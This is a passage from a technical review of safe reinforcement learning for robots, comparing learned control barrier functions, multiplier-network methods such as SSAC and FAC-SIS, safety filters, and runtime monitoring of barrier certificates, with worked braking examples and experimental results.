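In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (November 2025), Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues build the guarantee into training without needing the equations of motion. They use recorded one-step transitions and a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how far apart two next states can be, given the distance between the current states and actions.

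The method joins the sampled states into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, and makes the barrier W linear on each one. As with φ, low values are safe. At every corner of a triangle, some recorded action must satisfy

W(s′) + bLc < γW(s)

where b is the steepest slope of W, c is the size of the triangle and γ is a nonnegative number chosen for that triangle. If W(s) is at most zero, then W(s′) must be below zero. The extra term bLc is a safety margin large enough to cover every state between the corners.

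In the largest experiment, neighbouring samples were 0.02 apart and L was 4.05. For a barrier with a slope of 1, this requires a margin of about 0.11. Because of the margin, the method can certify only sets where the system moves inwards from the edge. In the braking example, it could not certify a policy that brakes just hard enough to hold the energy at zero.

Strong and colleagues tested the method on systems with two state variables, using between 441 and 10,201 sampled states. The largest sample is a grid with 101 values per variable. The same spacing with six variables would need about a trillion states, although the method can sample densely only where necessary. The standard way of constructing the triangles also becomes difficult beyond six dimensions, though newer algorithms have reached 17.

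This method was used without a multiplier network, but FAC-SIS already stores the type of data it needs. Its replay buffer holds up to 500,000 transitions. Spread evenly over four state variables, they would cover only about 27 values of each variable, and a policy's data are never spread evenly. A similar margin might work for a small robot if a trustworthy value for L were available.

### Monitoring a certificate in use

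A certificate that was valid in the laboratory can fail when conditions change. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, from October 2026, describes a statistical monitor for this problem. The monitor needs only the states that the system passes through, not the equations of motion or a simulator. It applies to noisy systems, where the barrier B is never negative and its expected value must not increase from one step to the next.

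The monitor tests the certificate by betting that B will rise. It starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it at each step by 1 + λδ, where δ is the latest change in B and λ is the size of the bet, set from past data (not a Lagrange multiplier). If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy makes the capital grow on average, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The monitor raises an alarm when it reaches 20. λ can't exceed 1/B, so if B rises steadily from 0.01, the alarm can't come before B reaches 0.2.

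In another experiment, the researchers added a disturbance to a simulated oscillator and found a state where the expected value of B increased, which proves that the certificate no longer held. Even so, none of a million trajectories left the safe set, although 47% triggered an alarm.

In a second system, with a learned policy and a learned barrier, 42.9% of trajectories left the safe set. Stopping the system at the first alarm reduced this to 22.7%. With valid certificates, the alarm rate stayed below 1% from every starting state at the standard setting.

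The largest test used a simulated robot arm with 134 state coordinates, far more than the exact methods can handle. The faults included a rotated command and a constant push on the hand. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the monitor, and in 19 when an alarm stopped it automatically. The monitor raised no alarms in 30 runs without a fault. These figures come from a sensitive setting that guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 27%. At the standard setting, 40 faulty runs still ended outside the workspace. In some runs the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated to trigger an alarm.

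As the paper says, a low alarm rate does not establish that a certificate is valid. The monitor tests only the states that the current policy visits, so it leaves other states unchecked, as do the 100 trajectories of FAC-SIS. The paper lists safe reinforcement learning as future work, and its experiments don't include a certificate trained with a multiplier network.

FAC-SIS would need a small change to use such a monitor, because its decrease condition allows the energy φ to rise while it is negative. The monitor could instead track max{φ, 0}, which never increases while the condition holds. If the dynamics are deterministic, as FAC-SIS assumes, betting is unnecessary because a single increase proves that the condition was violated. The engineer would still have to find out whether the policy missed a safe action or no safe action existed.

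## Comparison with control barrier function safety filters

A safety filter and a multiplier network can enforce the same rule on the same energy function. The filter corrects each action just before the robot executes it, whereas the network's multipliers change the policy over many updates. In several simulation studies, filters have prevented every violation during training, which SSAC and FAC-SIS have not done. However, each filter needed a way to predict the next state to do this, and SSAC and FAC-SIS don't need one.

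### Two multipliers for one constraint

Let u_r be the action that the policy proposes. The filter looks for the closest action that satisfies the constraint:

minimise ½‖u − u_r‖² subject to g(s, u) ≤ 0

Here g is the excess over the permitted energy, as before. If g is linear in the action, this is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly. With a single constraint, no solver is necessary. Write the excess as g(s, u) = p + q·u, where q measures how strongly the action affects it. The Lagrangian is

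½‖u − u_r‖² + μ( p + q·u )

Setting its derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = u_r − μq. The filter therefore shifts the proposal in the direction that lowers the excess fastest, and the multiplier μ sets the size of the shift. If the proposal already satisfies the constraint, μ is zero. Otherwise the corrected action satisfies it exactly, so

μ = max{ g(s, u_r), 0 } / ‖q‖²

In the braking example with k = 2, a vehicle closing at 3 m/s at zero energy or above has an excess of 0.3 − 0.205b. If the policy outputs zero braking, μ is 0.3/0.205² ≈ 7.1 and the filter raises the braking to 1.46 m/s². If the policy outputs 1 m/s², μ is 2.3 and the filter again raises the braking to 1.46 m/s². If the policy outputs at least 1.46 m/s², μ is zero.

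SSAC reaches the same braking with a multiplier of 4.9. The filter's multiplier is different because it scales the constraint relative to the distance from the proposed action u_r, rather than relative to reward. In effect, the filter solves SSAC's problem at one state with −½‖u − u_r‖² as the reward. It recomputes μ each time, so it avoids the oscillations and the spillover between neighbouring states seen in multiplier networks. SSAC needs many updates to learn λ(s), but its finished policy does not use a multiplier.

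The formula for μ cannot be used when q is zero, which is the relative-degree problem again. With φ0 as the index, q is −0.005 in the braking example, because braking barely changes the distance within 0.1 seconds. For a vehicle 1.2 m from the obstacle and closing at 3 m/s, the filter would have to command braking of 20 m/s², ten times the brakes' maximum.

When the actuators cannot deliver the correction, the quadratic program has no solution. Engineers often add a slack variable ε ≥ 0, which relaxes the constraint to g ≤ ε and adds a penalty of Kε to the objective. With k = 1 and a large K, the filter then brakes fully and the slack is 0.09. The multiplier cannot exceed K, so K caps it as λ_max does in SSAC.

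### What the two conditions allow

A filter can apply either the decrease condition or the discrete barrier condition,

h(s′) ≥ (1 − α)h(s)

where α lies between 0 and 1. With h = −φ this becomes φ(s′) ≤ (1 − α)φ(s), so at φ = −5 and α = 0.2 it allows at most −4 next, where the decrease condition allows anything below zero. At low energy, every action that satisfies the barrier condition with α < 1 also satisfies the decrease condition, but the reverse is not true.

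For a vehicle that coasts towards the obstacle at 3 m/s with k = 2, the energy φ rises by 0.3 per step. The barrier condition first requires braking when φ passes −1.5, at a distance of 8.5 m, and the decrease condition when φ passes −0.3, at 7.3 m. The barrier filter brakes gently at first, at about 0.5 m/s² when φ = −1, and harder as φ approaches zero. Under the decrease condition, the vehicle goes from coasting to braking at about 1.4 m/s² within two steps.

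At high energy, the barrier condition can be the stricter of the two. With α = 0.2 and η = 0.1, it is stricter above φ = 0.5, while the decrease condition is stricter below that value. From φ = 5, the decrease condition brings the energy below zero within 50 steps. The barrier condition reduces the energy faster at first but lets it approach zero without ever reaching it.

### Why a multiplier does not block an action

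The multiplier λ(s) acts only through the training loss, so it doesn't block individual unsafe actions. Suppose that in the same braking state the policy samples its braking from a normal distribution with mean 1.6 m/s² and standard deviation 0.2 m/s². The average excess is −0.028, so the next update lowers λ(s). Yet about a quarter of the draws fall below 1.46 m/s² and violate the decrease condition. A filter would raise each of these draws to 1.46 m/s².

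A safety filter requires extra computation at every control step, which can range from one line of arithmetic for the formula above to hundreds of simulator calls.

The two methods also differ in that SSAC seeks an optimum over policies, while a filter seeks one over single actions, as Ma and colleagues describe it. A filter picks the nearest safe action, regardless of the effect on later reward. If a robot is heading for a pillar, the smallest correction may be to brake, and the robot may then stand still in front of the pillar. SSAC can learn to steer around it. However, SSAC and a filtered agent earned nearly the same reward in Ma and colleagues' Safety Gym tests. One plausible reason is that a policy trained with a filter also receives less reward when the robot stops, so it can learn to propose the detour itself. SSAC might also get stuck, because its guarantee covers only a local optimum.

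### RL-CBF: filtering with a faulty model

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) starts from a rough model and corrects it during training by learning its error with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction an uncertainty range. The paper's filter, RL-CBF, applies the barrier condition to a pessimistic prediction, two standard deviations below the best estimate for 95% confidence. The paper restricts h to linear functions of the state, which keeps the constraint linear in the action.

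The filter includes a slack variable with a penalty weight of around 10¹². If the slack never exceeds ε anywhere in the larger set where h ≥ −ε/α, the system stays in that set. For example, with α = 0.2 and a maximum slack of 0.02, h cannot fall below −0.1.

Filtering can interfere with learning because an ordinary update improves the policy around the action it proposed, even if the filter made the robot do something else. For example, the policy may propose an action that would hit an obstacle, and the filter may steer the robot around it. Cheng and colleagues train a second network to reproduce the sum of all earlier corrections and add its output to the policy's proposal, so that the next update starts from what the robot did.

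RL-CBF was tested on two simulated tasks, each with two learning algorithms. In one, a pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright, and the initial model overstated both its mass and its length by 40%. In the other, the agent drove the fourth car in a line of five and had to keep 2 m from its neighbours. It had a crude model of its own car and an inaccurate model of the drivers in front and behind. The filtered agents never left the safe region during training. Without the filter, almost every trial of the car task included collisions, even late in training. By the last iteration of the pendulum task, the filter no longer intervened because the learned controller was already safe.

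These results are better than the theory guarantees, because the theory assumes that the model's error depends only on the state, while a wrong mass and length also change the effect of each unit of torque. The error happened to favour caution in one respect. The torque needed to hold a pendulum at an angle is proportional to mass times length, and the model overestimated it by a factor of 1.96. A model that underestimated this torque would have been a harder test.

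The 95% confidence is also weaker than it sounds. If it applied to each step separately and the errors were independent, the chance that all predictions in 200 steps fell within their ranges would be about 0.004%. Most prediction misses would be harmless because the system is usually far from its limit, but a guarantee needs a bound that holds at all states at once. Zhao, He and Liu (2022) object in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* that RL-CBF has no such bound.

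Cheng and colleagues also assume that the designer supplies a valid h. They list learning the safe set as future work, and FAC-SIS addresses this problem.

### The implicit safe set algorithm

Zhao and colleagues presented the first version of the implicit safe set algorithm in 2021 and the extended version in 2024. To check an action, the algorithm runs a simulator forward by one step, computes φ and restores the previous state. The simulator does not supply q, so the algorithm cannot use the formula for μ and has to search for a safe action.

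If the proposed action is unsafe, the search moves away from it in several random directions, doubling the step size until it reaches a safe action. It then narrows down the boundary between safe and unsafe actions by repeated halving. The robot executes the safe action found closest to the proposal. If no direction reaches a safe action, the algorithm tries finer and finer grids of actions until it finds one, then searches from there back towards the proposal. This always succeeds eventually if the index is valid and the safe actions fill at least a small region of the action space.

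For maximum braking a and top closing speed v, the full design rule for a valid index requires

n(σ + d_min^n + kv)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ a/v

The rule follows from requiring that φ not rise under full braking, when its rate of change is n·d^(n−1)·v − ka. The bracket equals d^n at the distance where φ reaches zero at top speed, which is the largest distance at which the robot must be able to stop φ from rising.

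The 2021 version assumed that the time between control steps was negligible. The extended paper uses a small robot driving past an obstacle in steps of 0.01 seconds to show why the step length matters. A filter that calculated with steps a thousand times shorter let the index jump to a large positive value partway through the run. With the correct step length, the index fell steadily until it was below zero.

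Zhao and colleagues then trained PPO agents in eight Safety Gym environments, with five seeds each, using the filter as a safeguard. They report no violations during or after training. The table gives results for four environments as percentages of unconstrained PPO's results. The cost rate covers all of training.

| Environment | Reward, with filter | Reward, PPO-Lagrangian | Cost rate, with filter | Cost rate, PPO-Lagrangian |
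|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 1 hazard of size 0.05 | 107.7% | 100.3% | 0% | 85.9% |
| Goal, 4 hazards of size 0.15 | 89.5% | 94.8% | 0% | 64.5% |
| Goal, 4 pillars of size 0.15 | 96.5% | 103.5% | 0% | 15.9% |
| Push, 4 hazards of size 0.15 | 72.7% | 72.0% | 0% | 74.8% |

Across all eight environments, the filtered agents averaged 95% of the reward earned by three other safe learning methods. With a single small hazard, PPO-Lagrangian prevented hardly any violations, presumably because the robot touched the hazard too rarely to learn from it; the filter does not depend on such contacts.

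This experiment tested the filter under ideal conditions. The filter queried the same simulator that ran the environment, so its predictions were exact. On a physical robot, the filter would need a separate simulator, and any errors in that simulator would affect its predictions.

The filter also worked without violations on a four-legged robot with 12 controls and 80 state variables. It took an average of 0.46 seconds to find a safe action for this robot, compared with 0.08 seconds for the two-control Point robot. In 0.46 seconds, the vehicle in the braking example travels 1.4 m at 3 m/s. The simulator accounts for 98% of the computing time. Zhao and colleagues note that the search directions are independent, so several processors could explore them in parallel.

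The filter was also tested on whether it could return a robot to safety after a violation. The extended algorithm has a component that keeps the robot from lingering in positions where the required decrease in energy is close to zero. In each test, the robot ran 20 trials from the same unsafe state and returned to the safe set within 100 steps.

In Safety Gym, Ma and colleagues found that an agent with this filter learned more slowly than SSAC. They suggest that SSAC's early violations gave it more rewarding experience to learn from. The learning algorithms alone could explain the difference, since SSAC reuses old data and the filtered agent's algorithm, PPO, does not. They could not run the filter on the intersection task because the traffic simulator, SUMO, cannot return vehicles to an earlier state.

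For robots without a simulator, the 2022 paper by Zhao, He and Liu uses a Gaussian process trained in advance. In a test with a two-joint robot arm, they divided the arm's range of positions and speeds into a grid and collected one transition per grid state, 2,516 in total. From these they derived a k of 2.54 and a guarantee with 99% confidence. An arbitrary k of 0.1 left many states without a safe action. The grid covers the arm's whole range, so on a physical robot some of the data would probably have to come from dangerous positions.

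A standard Gaussian process becomes too slow with large datasets, so the Safety Gym experiments used an approximation called a deep Gaussian process, which does not preserve the guarantee. The agents in these experiments had about 1% as many violations as unconstrained PPO, whereas the filter had none when its predictions were exact.

### CRABS: a learned certificate that gates exploration

CRABS, the algorithm in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, is the filter most similar to FAC-SIS. Both learn the certificate and the policy together. CRABS also learns a model of the dynamics and starts from a safe policy that receives almost no reward.

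The barrier has the form

h(s) = 1 − log(1 + e^(f(s) − f(s₀))) − B(s)

where f is a neural network, s₀ is the starting state and B is a function that the designer makes close to zero at safe states and greater than 1 at unsafe ones. At s₀ the logarithm is log 2, so h is about 0.31 and the starting state always counts as safe. At an unsafe state h is always negative. Training therefore cannot produce the counterpart of an index with σ = −10, whatever values the network takes.

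Training only has to ensure that the policy never leaves the certified set, where h ≥ 0. The algorithm searches for the worst counterexamples, certified states from which the policy might leave the set, and adjusts the barrier and the policy to remove them. Another term in its loss encourages the certified set to grow. FAC-SIS, by contrast, averages its loss over states the agent has visited, so a rare bad state has little influence.

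To explore, CRABS draws several random actions and executes one that every model in an ensemble of neural networks predicts will keep the next state in the certified set. If it finds none, it uses the certified policy. (The printed algorithm accepts any action with a predicted h of at least −1, which is probably a misprint for 0, since the text requires the next state to stay in the set.) New data make the models more accurate near the edge of the set, which lets the set expand.

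The experiments used four tasks with a pendulum or a pole on a cart, three of which reward behaviour close to the safety limit. In one of these, the agent gets more reward the further the pole swings, but the pole must not fall below horizontal. CRABS had no violations in four runs of each task. The four other methods had many, and even on the simple pendulum they needed at least 80 unsafe episodes. With no violations in 16 runs, the true share of runs with violations could be as high as about 17%, at 95% confidence.

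A version of CRABS with a handcrafted barrier had many violations and low reward, possibly because the safeguard policy sometimes could not find an action that kept the state in the set. This agrees with the FAC-SIS experiments, where a handcrafted index also did worse than a learned one.

CRABS was tested only on tasks with two to four state variables, because learned models of larger systems were not accurate enough. The CRABS paper does not claim a formal guarantee. SSAC was tested on robots with dozens of lidar readings, and the CRABS results do not show that it could replace SSAC on those robots.

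### Filters that disappear, and filters that plan ahead

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a filter only during training. The filter corrects each unsafe action the policy proposes, and an extra reward term encourages the policy to propose actions that need no correction. The trained policy then runs without a filter, as SSAC's does.

Their main application is a humanoid robot. A filter on every joint would be slow and would need an accurate model, so they filter the motion of a simplified model, such as the velocity of the robot's centre of mass. For this model the quadratic program has the closed-form solution derived above. Suppose the robot is 0.3 m from the limit, α(h) is 2h and the policy's action would move it towards the limit at 1 m/s. The maximum speed under the rule is 0.6 m/s, so μ is 0.4 and the filter subtracts 0.4 m/s. They prove that the error from applying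 this continuous-time rule in discrete steps vanishes as the steps become shorter, and consider 0.01 seconds short enough.

A Unitree G1 robot trained this way in simulation avoided obstacles and climbed real stairs without a filter, under commands that would have made policies trained without the method fail. This is stronger evidence of transfer to hardware than SSAC's intersection test, in which only the controller was real. But removing the filter removes its guarantee, and in Chauhan and Garg's comparison, CBF-RL policies collided in more than 10% of test episodes on every system.

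*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) keeps the barrier in the controller permanently. Its agent, PECTS, learns an ensemble of models and a neural barrier. At each step it simulates many action sequences, discards those that violate the barrier condition and executes the first action of the best remaining sequence. Because it compares whole sequences, it can choose a detour where a one-step filter would only brake. PECTS learns the barrier from a sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe, so nobody has to specify the safe set in advance.

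PECTS also allows for randomness, while SSAC and FAC-SIS assume there is none. It requires the expected value of h at the next step to be at least κh(s), with κ between 0 and 1. Kaypak and colleagues bound the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed number of steps. For κ = 0.99, 100 steps, a starting value of h = 1 and normally distributed disturbances that give h a standard deviation of at most 0.02 per step, their bound is about 9%, which is still high for a robot near people. An earlier bound, which uses only the range of the network's output, is 68%. Both bounds require the barrier condition to hold for the real system, but PECTS can check it only in its learned models.

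### Filtering a policy with its own certificate

SSAC already has most of what a filter needs. Its safety critic estimates the excess for any proposed action without a simulator, and the critic's gradient can replace q in the formula for μ. The critic is not exactly linear, so the filter might need to repeat the correction a few times, but each repetition would take only one evaluation of a small network. The policy would still learn to plan for reward, and the filter would correct the unsafe actions that the policy's randomness produces.

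If the critic can be wrong by up to e, the filter would have to accept only actions with a predicted excess of at most −e − η_s, where η_s is any extra margin the designer wants. This guarantees an acceptable true excess only if some action still passes when the critic overestimates the excess by e. Even with no extra margin, full braking must therefore have a true excess of −2e or less. At 3 m/s, full braking gives an excess of −0.01 for k = 1.5, −0.11 for k = 2 and −0.31 for k = 3, so the filter can tolerate critic errors of up to 0.005, 0.055 and 0.155 respectively. A more cautious index makes the filter more tolerant of errors, but at k = 3 the vehicle has to start slowing at 10 m.

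An untrained critic would be useless as a filter, so this combination would not by itself prevent the earliest violations. Preventing those would require a safe starting policy, as in CRABS, or a critic trained in advance. Also, once the filter blocks every action it classifies as unsafe, the replay buffer receives few new examples of such actions. SSAC's multiplier update would still work in principle, because it evaluates actions newly sampled from the policy, not the ones the robot executed, but it would increasingly rely on the critic's estimates for untried actions.

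No published experiment appears to have put such a filter around a policy trained with FAC-SIS. The filter would protect against mistakes by the policy, but an error in the learned index would affect both the policy and the filter. With σ = −10, the policy would be trained as if every action were safe, and the filter would allow every action. A second check that does not use the index, such as one based on measured stopping distance, could still stop the vehicle.
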